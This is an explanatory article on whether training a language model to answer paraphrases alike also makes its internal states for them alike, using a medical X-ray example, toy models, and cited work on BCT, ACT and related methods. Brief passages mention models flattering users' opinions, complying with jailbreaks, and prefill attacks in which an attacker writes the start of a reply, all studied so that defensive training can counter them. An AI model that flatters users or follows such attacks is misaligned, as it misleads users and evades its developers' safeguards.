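# Does training a language model to answer paraphrases alike also make it represent them alike?

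## What does it mean for paraphrases to converge inside a language model?

Language models can give different answers to two questions that mean the same thing. Developers can reduce these disagreements by training a model on reworded questions until its answers match. Matching answers don't show whether the model now represents the two wordings alike or still handles them differently and has changed only its final answer.

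MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, can contradict itself when a question is reworded. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked it two questions about the same chest X-ray. It answered "Is there pleural effusion?" with a confident yes and "Is pleural fluid present?" with a slight no. A pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs, so the questions ask about the same thing and one of the answers must be wrong.

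### From words to an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

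Each layer adds something to the vector it receives. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector. Attn is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. MLP is the contribution of a small network that works on each position separately. Chat models usually end every prompt with the same few tokens, so two paraphrases start from an identical vector at the last position. Any difference between them at that position comes from attention to the earlier words. That difference stays in the stream unless a later layer writes something that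 cancels it.

After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from the scores into probabilities. For a yes/no question only two of these matter, and the margin is the difference between them:

$$m = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

A positive margin means the model favours yes. The effusion question had a margin of 8.75, or odds of roughly 6,300 to 1 in favour of yes. The fluid question had a margin of −0.625, or odds of a little under 2 to 1 in favour of no. The rewording therefore lowered the margin by 9.375, a large shift, but left the model only slightly in favour of the wrong answer.

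### Counting disagreements

A paraphrase flips the answer when the two margins have opposite signs. The flip rate is the share of paraphrase pairs whose answers disagree. Some researchers instead count the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer. If a question has four paraphrases and one flips the answer, the pair-level rate is 25% and the question-level rate is 100%, so a flip rate can mislead when the counting method isn't stated.

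Both counts treat one wording as the original. A third measure, pairwise consistency, treats all wordings equally. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, credit it to Elazar and colleagues (2021):

$$\text{Cons}(Y) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}(y_i = y_j)$$

Here n is the number of wordings, yᵢ is the answer to wording i, and the indicator is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. If a model answers yes to four wordings out of five, 12 of the 20 ordered pairs agree, so consistency is 0.6 whichever wording got the odd answer. The pair-level flip rate, which compares each paraphrase with the original, is 25% if a paraphrase got the odd answer and 100% if the original did.

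The formula counts only exact matches, so "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" would count as inconsistent, as Raj and colleagues point out. This matters little for yes/no questions but a lot for free text. None of these measures captures correctness, so a model that answers yes to everything scores a perfect 1. They also don't detect a margin that falls from 8 to 0.5 without crossing zero, so it helps to report the size of the margin difference as well.

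It is common for a paraphrase to change a model's answer, at least in medical models. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested nine models on 26,850 chest X-ray questions with 92,856 paraphrases and found flip rates from 3% to 37%. Its method section counts flips by question and its main results table by paraphrase, so the range is more reliable than any single figure. Swapping in a synonym flipped 6–8% of answers, while small changes of framing, such as "Is there any sign of X?" for "Is there X?", flipped 25–35%.

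A language model kept only the paraphrases that it judged would have the same yes/no answer as the original question for every possible chest X-ray. A model from a different company agreed with these judgments on 458 of 500 pairs. This agreement is good but not perfect, so some of the flips may be reasonable responses to a real difference in meaning.

### Fine-tuning, and what goes into a training pair

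Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Many of the experiments on consistency use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are so thin that their product can change W in only a few directions. LoRA takes little compute, and it also makes it easy to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, recover the original model by switching the added matrices off, so they need only one set of weights for both versions.

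Output-level consistency training fine-tunes a model with a loss that compares only its answers, or its answer probabilities, across versions of a prompt. Activation-level consistency training compares the model's internal states instead.

The "versions" can be a paraphrase pair, meaning two prompts that ask the same thing in different words, like the effusion and fluid questions. They can also be a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt, which is the clean prompt plus an irrelevant cue or some framing text. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives an arithmetic example. The clean prompt asks for 2 + 2 and offers the options 4 and 5, and the wrapped prompt adds a sentence at the start claiming that a math expert usually picks 5.

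Most of the direct evidence about what happens inside consistency-trained models comes from clean prompts and wrapped versions of them, which contain added text. Irpan and colleagues used such prompts throughout to study flattery of the user's opinions and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). Gautam and colleagues extended the approach to four more kinds of failure, again by adding something to a prompt or its context.

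These results may not carry over to paraphrases. A wrapped prompt contains the clean prompt word for word, so the model can in principle reach the clean state by giving the extra text no weight. A paraphrase has no extra text to ignore, so the model has to treat "pleural fluid" and "effusion" as the same thing. However, a wrapped prompt also contains more information. If a user mentions liking answer A and later asks which answer they liked, the model needs to have kept that fact. A model may therefore be right to represent clean and wrapped prompts differently, but there is much less reason to represent two paraphrases differently.

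### Two hypotheses, and two questions inside them

Suppose output-level training has succeeded and both pleural questions now get a yes.

Merging is the hypothesis that the model's internal states for the two wordings become nearly the same at some layer and stay that way. Every later layer then receives nearly the same input, so the answers match.

Late correction is the hypothesis that the paraphrases' internal states stay different and a change near the output makes the answers match. The model would still process "pleural fluid" in the way that used to lead to no, but the last layers would shift the margin back toward yes.

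Each hypothesis combines a claim about whether the states become alike with a claim about the depth at which training makes its change, and one can be true without the other. An early layer could write a signal favouring "yes" into both streams and leave every other difference between the wordings untouched, in which case the change is early but the states have not merged. Or the states for the two wordings could stay different through most of the network and become alike only in the last few layers. This is merging by the definition above, though it happens at the same depth as a late correction would.

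Ordinary training already brings paraphrases together to some extent. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared sentences with their paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care", inside DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, with no consistency training. Similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Randomly paired sentences scored 0 in every layer.

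Their score measures whether a sentence and its nearest neighbour have paraphrases that are also close to each other. Shifting or rotating all the paraphrase vectors together would leave the score unchanged, so a sentence can be far from its own paraphrase even when the score is high. Still, the result makes merging a matter of degree, since training could at most make paraphrases more alike than they already were, or keep them alike for longer.

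*Hallucination-R1* (2026) looked at true paraphrases that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. It converted the state at each layer into vocabulary scores, as if the model had to answer at that point. The preference between the right and the wrong answer differed little between the two wordings in early and middle layers, and more in late ones. But Lincroft and colleagues note that with this technique, early layers often hold no readable answer. A difference that matters later may also be present in early layers without showing up in the vocabulary scores. The result therefore doesn't establish that the wordings diverge only in late layers, or that a fix should be applied there.

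### Three tools

Activation distance is how far apart a model's internal states for two prompts are at a given layer and token position. Irpan and colleagues base theirs on straight-line distance in the residual stream. With wrapped prompts, they can align the closing text that both prompts share. Paraphrases seldom match word for word, so they have to be compared at their closing tokens or by averaging over the sentence. The result also depends on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations on the same prompts before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The raw vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Similarities were as low as 0.557 when a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, re-expressed the same activations as long lists of mostly inactive features.

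A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Here the property would be which of the two wordings the model received. A probe that succeeds on new questions shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because another classifier might have found it.

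Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and observes the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again with one stored activation put in place of its own.

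If the answer moves from Rome to Paris, the copied activation carried the relevant information. They recommend measuring the effect by the margin, the difference between the two answers' scores, rescaled so that 0 is the unpatched run and 1 is full restoration. In the pleural example, a patch that raised the fluid question's margin from −0.625 to about 4.06 would score one half.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying an activation from the good run into the bad one tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Even a clear success doesn't identify a unique mechanism, because other pathways may work equally well, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses.

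Once a trained model answers yes to both wordings, patching states between them will probably give a yes under either hypothesis. A more informative test copies the trained model's middle-layer state on the fluid question into the untrained model, whose remaining layers then produce the answer. If that answer is yes, training had already changed the state enough by that layer to produce it.

| Tool | Merging by the middle layers predicts | Late correction predicts |
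|---|---|---|
| Activation distance between the wordings | Falls well below the untrained model's, and stays low in later layers | Stays near the untrained model's, or grows |
| Probe for which wording the model received | Accuracy drops towards chance | Accuracy stays high until close to the output |
| Patching a middle-layer state from the trained into the untrained model | The answer is corrected | The answer still flips |

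The distance and the probe test whether the states become alike, while the patch tests where training made its change. So the early signal that leaves the wordings otherwise distinct would give a large distance, an accurate probe and a successful patch, which fits neither column. In-between results are also likely. "Nearly the same" has no agreed threshold, and a distance that shrinks by a third is hard to interpret without comparing it with the distance between two unrelated questions at the same layer.

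## Can a model give matching answers from unlike internal states?

Yes, because a yes/no answer depends on very little of the internal state. The model's final step holds one fixed vector u for each token in the vocabulary. It scores a token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with h, the state at the last position after the last layer. Leaving out a rescaling of h, the margin is

$$m = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$$

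The margin measures how far h extends along a single direction. If h has 4,096 numbers, it can move along any of 4,095 independent directions at right angles to that one without changing the margin. The rescaling in models such as Llama stretches or shrinks the whole vector, so it can weaken the margin but can't change its sign.

A loss that compares only the margins of two paraphrases constrains their internal states in just one direction, so many different arrangements of those states satisfy the loss equally well.

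### A worked example with two numbers

A toy model's state at some late layer might be just two numbers, (x₁, x₂). The first is the margin, whose sign decides between yes and no. The second is something the final step doesn't use, such as a trace of how the user phrased the question. Two paraphrases produce the states a = (2, 0) and b = (−1, 3). Their margins are 2 and −1, so the model answers yes to the first and no to the second. The distance between the states is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24.

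Suppose training now changes this layer, using a loss that is zero when the two margins match. All four rules below reach zero loss. The last column shows the results of applying them to c = (−1, 2), a third wording of the same question that was not in the training data.

| Rule | New state | a becomes | b becomes | Distance from a to b | c becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (x₁, x₂) | (2, 0) | (−1, 3) | 4.24 | (−1, 2): no |
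| Merge | (x₁ + x₂, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | (1, 0): yes |
| Keep | (x₁ + x₂, x₂) | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | 3 | (1, 2): yes |
| Threshold | add 3 to x₁ only if x₂ is at least 3 | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | 3 | (−1, 2): no |
| Stretch | (x₁ + x₂, 2x₂) | (2, 0) | (2, 6) | 6 | (1, 4): yes |

Merge and Keep produce the same margin, x₁ + x₂, for every possible state, so no test of answers alone could tell them apart, even on wordings absent from training. They also make the same mistakes. For example, both answer yes to a question at (−2, 3) whose right answer is no. But Keep leaves a and b 3 units apart, and a probe that checked whether x₂ was above 1.5 would identify the wording every time.

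Keep and Threshold, on the other hand, both send a to one point and b to another, and these points are the same under either rule, so the distance between the trained pair is 3 in both cases. But Keep gives the right answer on the new wording, c, and Threshold doesn't, because it has in effect memorised the value of x₂ that came up in training. Testing on new wordings is the only way to tell Threshold from the rules that generalise. A remaining distance does not by itself mean poor generalisation, and the rule that brings the distance to zero does no better on c than Keep does.

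Stretch increases the distance between the states from 4.24 before training to 6, yet the loss is still zero. Successful output-level training could therefore move the internal states of paraphrases further apart.

A fall in distance can also mislead. The squared distance is the squared gap in margins plus the squared gap in everything else, which for a and b is 9 + 9 = 18. Making the margins match removes the first 9, so the distance under Keep falls by 29% even though x₂ hasn't changed. In a real model the margin is one direction among thousands, so this effect may be much smaller, but a modest fall near the output is still weak evidence of merging.

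Gradient descent changes a weight only when the change affects the loss. In this example, the weights that write x₂ don't affect the loss, so they stay the same and x₂ passes through. By default, the toy model would therefore keep representing the wordings differently. In a real network, a weight in an early layer shifts many directions at once, and later layers use some of those directions to compute the margin, so whether output training alone makes the internal states more alike has to be measured.

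A stricter loss could compare the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary instead of two. Because there are usually many more tokens than directions, an exact match across all tokens would generally force the two final states to coincide after rescaling. But this loss would directly constrain only the last layer, and a near match isn't enough. Nielsen and Marconato (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, doesn't guarantee similar representations.

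Their proof covers a family of models that includes language models, and they saw the same effect in image classifiers. The proof compares two models rather than one model on two prompts, so it supports the argument here only by analogy. They also defined another measure of the gap, under which a small gap does imply similar representations. This suggests that representations are free to differ partly because of how a loss measures agreement.

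### Similar states, different answers

Similar internal states can also give different answers. In the two-number model, the states (0.05, 1) and (−0.05, 1) are only 0.1 apart but give opposite answers, while (8, 1) and (1, 1) are 7 apart and both give a yes. When the margin is close to zero, as it was for the pleural fluid question, a tiny difference in state can flip the answer.

Attention can also separate two paraphrases again after they reach nearly the same state at the last position in, say, layer 20. If one uses "pleural fluid" and the other "effusion", those words still have their own states at earlier positions, and attention in layer 21 can bring in information from them. Similar states at one position in a middle layer therefore guarantee the same answer only if the later layers bring in nothing different.

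A counting experiment on a model with no consistency training gives a small example with true paraphrases. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave Llama-3.2-3B a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked for the count in five different wordings. Venkatesh then converted the state entering layer 26 of 28 into vocabulary scores and noted which digit or number scored highest.

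Wordings with the same top decoded number did not always get the same answer. The top decoded number was 10 for both the original instruction and a "how many" version, but the model answered 14 to the original and 10 to the "how many" version. For three other wordings the top decoded number was 8, and the model answered 10 to one of them and 8 to the other two.

The same decoded value doesn't imply the same internal state, because it is only the top-ranked number. It doesn't show how far ahead that number was, or anything about the rest of the vector. A block in layer 26 pushed towards 14 and away from 10 under both of the first two wordings, by 1.75 for the original and 1.06 for "how many". If 10 had a smaller lead under the original wording, the same kind of push could flip that answer and not the other. Venkatesh instead places the trigger for the wrong answer in earlier layers. The experiment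 used only one prompt per wording, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

The same experiment suggests that late layers can change an answer without erasing the earlier information. At layer 26, where 14 replaced 10 under the original wording, a linear probe could still recover the true count almost perfectly (R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). But each extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have been measuring the prompt's length.

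*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) studied words with two meanings, such as "bank", in three models with no extra training. It measured the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way, between a model's states for the same word in two contexts. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance for words with unrelated meanings rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones. But the model's next-word predictions, read out at each layer, kept diverging and were furthest apart in the late layers. The distance between states also rose and then partly fell in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-3B.

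Unlike paraphrases, the two contexts in each pair differ in meaning, so the model should predict different words. The researchers also kept only pairs whose predictions already differed by a set amount, which partly explains the late divergence. The states were still not nearly identical after the distance between them partly fell. In Llama-3.2-3B the late-layer distance was 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the same word in a reordered sentence, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The finding that applies to paraphrases is that states can move closer together on a standard measure while the predictions they lead to move apart.

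Scott and colleagues also copied the state at one token position from one context into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next words then matched the first context. About 95% matched when they copied in late layers, but only 23% to 41% did in early layers, depending on the model and the type of word. The pairs they selected could already share up to 40% of these words without copying, so copying in early layers apparently had almost no effect, probably because later attention brings the original context back in. Two prompts can therefore have the same state at one position in an early layer and still give different outputs.

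### Two prompts almost never reach exactly the same state

Merge sends two different inputs to a single point. In a real transformer this essentially can't happen. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different states at the last position. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of starting weights. The argument goes as follows:

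1. Fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. The components of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness in which a power series describes the function near every point. The squared distance is then real-analytic too.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, in the way that a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the prompts. For example, an attention head can copy the first token on which they differ into the last position.
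3. Random starting weights have probability zero of landing in a set with no volume.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region that has volume into a set that has none. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, a finite number of training steps and step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone can still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

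The researchers also looked for collisions directly, comparing the last-position states of about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts taken from sources such as Wikipedia and code repositories. No pair came within 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. These are minimum distances over mostly unrelated texts, so they don't show how close paraphrases get.

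In the two-number model, Merge multiplies x₂ by exactly zero. The theorem in effect rules out training that reaches exactly zero, but training could easily reach 0.01. The rule (x₁ + x₂, 0.01x₂) leaves a and b 0.03 apart, which satisfies the theorem and would count as merging for any practical purpose. Convergence between paraphrases must therefore be a matter of degree, which is why the definition of merging requires only that states be "nearly the same".

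The theorem also affects how to interpret a probe. If different prompts always have different states, the state identifies the wording in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the states at all positions of one layer. It recovered every token of 100 test prompts in GPT-2 Small. So when a probe for the wording drops to chance, the state still contains that information, but in a form that is hard for a simple classifier to use.

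Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, cites this theorem and explains that it is compatible with strong convergence because the states of different questions can be close together in the directions that carry the answer and still differ in other directions. Rana asked four open models 2,256 factual questions that had only 62 different answers, such as countries and languages. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the last-position states of the questions that received that answer, then checked how often a new question's state was nearest the average for its own answer.

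In Llama-3.1-8B, this share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later reached 94%. In the other three models, the jump also happened within a single layer, between 62% and 71% of the way through the network. Averages that Rana built from plainly worded questions worked just as well on rewordings, including chatty ones that began with a greeting. So in an ordinary model, the representations of true paraphrases that get the same answer do cluster in the second half of the network.

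But unrelated questions with the same answer can also have similar internal states. The average state for a country, computed from questions about people's citizenship, could also be used to identify that country as the answer to questions about towns and films. So the similarity reflects the shared answer at least as much as any shared meaning. The averages also match the answer the model gave, even when it was wrong, so a rewording that changed the answer would presumably produce a state near a different average.

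Consistency training may bring the states of two wordings closer in the later layers simply because the wordings now get the same answer. That closeness is weak evidence that the model handles the wordings alike in earlier layers. The two-number model is too simple here because it puts everything about the answer into x₁. When Rana removed the directions that the final step uses to score the answer names, the averages in Llama-3.1-8B still identified 94% of answers, so the shared answer also affects other parts of the state.

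Rana's interventions also fit the point about attention. Rana subtracted the wrong answer's average state from the right answer's and added the difference to the last-position state. This corrected at most 1% of wrong answers when done before the jump, but between 83% and 97% when done 90% of the way through the network. Rana suggests that the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there, but didn't test this.

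### How alike are paraphrases before any consistency training?

Acevedo and colleagues still provide the best baseline for true paraphrases. They found that similarity in DeepSeek-V3 was high in the central layers and dropped at the last. The much smaller Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B showed broadly the same pattern, though similarity in Gemma peaked earlier and then dipped.

Their main score compares neighbours, but a second test comes closer to measuring how similar a sentence is to its own paraphrase. For each sentence, they ranked all the paraphrases in a set of roughly 2,000 by cosine similarity to it. At the best layer of DeepSeek-V3, the right paraphrase was in the top three for 85% of sentences. When they removed from each sentence's vector the component it shared with other sentences of the same grammatical pattern, the figure rose to 90%. Apparently, some of the difference between paraphrases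 is grammatical, and simple subtraction can remove it.

Grammatical form also persists in the states of the central layers, where paraphrases are most alike. When the researchers compared the last six tokens, sentences with the same pattern and unrelated meanings had a similarity above 0.7 in every layer. This result resembles Keep more than Merge. However, the sentences had at most ten words, and longer questions might behave differently.

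Computer code allows a cleaner test, because the rules of a programming language guarantee that two versions mean the same thing, while the equivalence of two English questions is a matter of judgment. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) rewrote programs without changing what they do, for example by adding a space or changing a variable name from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. They gave both versions to nine models for tasks such as fixing bugs and translating code between programming languages. On average, changing the naming style switched the output between correct and incorrect in 9.26% of cases, and changing the spacing did so in 8.29%.

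They then compared internal states in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at the last token of each piece of code that a rewrite had changed. Cosine similarity between the two versions was almost 0 at the input, rose and mostly stabilised in the middle layers, and fell again at the last layer. English paraphrases showed the same pattern, though on a different measure.

Two spacing changes were exceptions, with similarity staying low even in the middle layers. One put a space inside an empty pair of brackets, and the other put a space between a closing bracket and a full stop. Li and colleagues suggest that the model treats these versions as different in meaning, and they link both changes to high rates of altered results. But their list of the most disruptive spacing changes includes the first and not the second. Of the spacings whose frequency the researchers checked on GitHub, these two were also the rarest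 relative to the usual form, at under 0.2%. Ordinary training may lead a model to represent two forms alike only when it has included enough of both, in which case unusual paraphrases would start further apart than common ones.

A plausible reason why similarity falls at the last layer is that the state there has to predict the next token, which often differs between two paraphrases, particularly in the middle of a sentence. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found something related in *Layer by Layer*, where they used the states from each layer as general-purpose summaries of a text. Averaged over 32 tasks such as classification and clustering, the best middle layer beat the last layer by 2% to 16%. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for predicting text.

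If this is right, the fall should shrink or disappear at a position where both versions lead to the same next token, such as just before the model answers. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) reports a result that fits this prediction. It compared English questions about cause and effect with Chinese translations and with reordered versions, using only pairs where the model answered both versions correctly. At the final token of the causal chain, all the pairs reached fairly high cosine similarity in the last layers, although Chinese questions and their reordered versions were much less alike in the middle layers.

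The study concludes that a successful model forms functionally equivalent representations regardless of surface form, but this claim is stronger than the measurement supports. The study kept only correct pairs, so both members of each pair lead to the same answer, which Rana's results suggest is enough to bring states together. Cosine similarity can also be high even for unrelated tokens when a few large components dominate every vector, a problem that Scott and colleagues discuss at length.

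## How do output-level and activation-level training work?

Both kinds of training start from a model that already represents paraphrases somewhat alike, and both penalise the disagreement that remains. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the penalty in a general form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[\, d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\ f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big) \right]$$

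Here x is a question, and τ₁ and τ₂ give two versions of it, such as two paraphrases. The function f picks out part of what a model with weights θ computes for each version, d measures how far apart the two results are, and 𝔼 is the average over questions and versions.

Training is output-level if f returns answer probabilities, and activation-level if f returns the residual stream, the attention weights or the inner state of an MLP. The choice of f mostly determines the measure d, because probability distributions and vectors need different measures. The choice of versions determines what the model learns to disregard, and the versions can differ in something other than wording. In one method that Africa and Mani tested, the model answers a question plainly, then with step-by-step reasoning, then as structured data. The method keeps an example for training only if the plain answer agrees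 with at least one of the others.

A model that computes the same f for every input, for instance by always answering yes, has zero loss under this formula alone but is useless. Most methods avoid this by computing one side of the comparison with a frozen copy of the model from before training. When a clean prompt is paired with a wrapped one, the clean prompt is the obvious choice for the frozen side. Neither of two paraphrases is an obvious reference, so the method must also choose which answer to train toward. The output-level methods differ mainly in how they make this choice.

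### Output-level training

Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Irpan and colleagues credit to Chua and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The starting model answers the clean prompt, and the developer saves the answer.
2. The developer attaches the saved answer to the wrapped prompt.
3. One pass of fine-tuning through these examples makes the saved answer more probable after the wrapped prompt, token by token.

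The loss in the third step is cross-entropy, the same loss as in ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid p_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<t}\right)$$

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the saved answer and y with the subscript <t is everything before it. If the model gives "4" a probability of 20% after the wrapped prompt, the loss on that token is 1.61, and if it gives "4" a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11.

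The saved answer is a single sample. If the starting model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, the average loss over many samples equals the KL divergence between the clean and wrapped answer distributions, plus a constant. Some experiments compute this divergence directly. Gautam and colleagues did so to defend against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. They compared the next-token probabilities at the end of the clean prompt with those at each position along the attacker's words. They also call this BCT, though the loss is different.

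The target can also be much longer than a yes or a no. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their BCT targets include the whole reasoning trace, which can be thousands of tokens long.

BCT trains a model to repeat its answer to the clean prompt, so that answer has to be good. For their jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples depending on the model. A developer can't filter paraphrases this way without knowing the right answer. If BCT were applied to the pleural questions, MedGemma would learn to answer yes to both if the effusion wording were the clean prompt, and no to both if the fluid wording were.

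A symmetric loss avoids having to pick a reference. The KL divergence from one distribution P to another Q is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It generally changes when P and Q swap places, so the symmetric version adds the two directions together. Sadanandan and Behzadan used this kind of loss to train MedGemma on true paraphrase pairs. For a yes/no question the sum simplifies to

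$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = (p - q)(m_1 - m_2)$$

where p and q are the probabilities of yes under the two wordings and m₁ and m₂ are the margins. For the pleural questions, p is 0.9998, q is 0.35 and the margins differ by 9.375, so the loss is about 6.1. It reaches zero only when the margins match. Like the margin loss in the two-number model, it leaves the rest of the internal state free, and a model that always answered yes by the same margin would satisfy it too.

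Differentiating the formula shows that, at the starting point, a small increase in the fluid question's margin reduces the loss about four times as much as an equal decrease in the effusion question's margin. Training therefore mostly moves the hesitant answer towards the confident one, whether or not the confident one is right.

Swarm distillation, a method from Zhou and colleagues (2022), extends the idea to many wordings. Each training step draws two wordings of a question, and each one's answer distribution serves as a fixed target for the other. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, prove what this adds up to. Let q₁ to q_K be the target distributions from K wordings, p the distribution that training adjusts, and q̄ the average of the targets. Then

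$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p) = \text{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \bar q)$$

The last sum doesn't contain p, so training can't affect it. The rest pulls the answer to every wording towards the average. For the pleural questions, the average probability of yes is 0.67, which is a margin of 0.73. Both answers would move towards a weak yes, and the confident correct answer would lose most of its margin. If most wordings got a confident wrong answer, the average would be wrong too.

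Flip-Flop Consistency is Hejabi and colleagues' attempt to aim at a better target than the average. For each question with several wordings, it does the following:

1. It scores each possible answer under each wording by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and records the top answer.
2. It finds the answer that more than half of the wordings received. If there isn't one, it skips the question.
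3. It raises the probability of this majority answer under every wording, using cross-entropy.
4. It takes the few wordings that favour the majority answer by the widest margin as a reference group. A KL term pulls the other wordings towards the group's average distribution.
5. A Jensen-Shannon term pulls the members of the reference group towards each other.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages a set of distributions and then takes the mean KL divergence from each one to that average. Unlike KL, it treats all the distributions alike and has an upper limit. If the model already gives every wording the same answer by a wide enough margin, the method skips step 4 and applies step 5 to all the wordings.

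Suppose five wordings of the pleural question had margins of 8.75, 6, 4, 1 and −0.625, so the majority answer is yes. If the reference group has two members, the KL term pulls the last three wordings towards the first two, although the model already answers yes to the third and fourth.

The majority answer can be wrong. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models in the study, had a strict majority answer on 93.9% of validation questions. Those answers scored 59.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. On one dataset, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the score was 1.2, probably because the majority answer was nearly always the same one. On that dataset, the loss would mostly reinforce the model's tendency to give that answer.

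The study varied the wording by putting the same content into different templates, with 4 to 15 templates per dataset. A template can change the wording of the answer options as well as the question. These prompts are more like paraphrase pairs than like clean and wrapped prompts, because no version contains a misleading cue.

### When "representation alignment" means outputs

Flip-Flop Consistency is output-level training. Hejabi and colleagues call the divergence part of the method a "representation alignment loss", but it compares the model's probabilities over the vocabulary at the tokens of the majority answer. The loss doesn't use internal states, which the researchers examined only after training. Any change in the similarity of those states is therefore a side effect, which makes the method useful evidence on whether training outputs alone brings the states together.

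Its divergence terms do cover the whole vocabulary, so they constrain the final state more tightly than a loss on a yes/no margin would.

The paper likewise describes swarm distillation as aligning representations, though by its own account that method also matches output distributions. Africa and Mani make a similar slip. When describing the experimental setup, they say that BCT minimises distances between internal representations, but they define BCT as training on the saved answer.

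### Activation-level training

Activation Consistency Training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares the residual stream directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,\ell}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \text{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,\ell}(p_{\text{clean}})\big) \right\|^2\right]$$

Here h is the residual stream at token position t and layer ℓ, and the average runs over all layers and all matching positions. The clean state is a fixed target because it comes from θ_init, the weights before training, and the stop-gradient, sg, marks it as a constant. If the target could move, training could lower the loss by shifting the clean state towards the wrapped one, or by moving both to a point that carries no information. The loss covers only the prompt, so ACT needs no saved answers.

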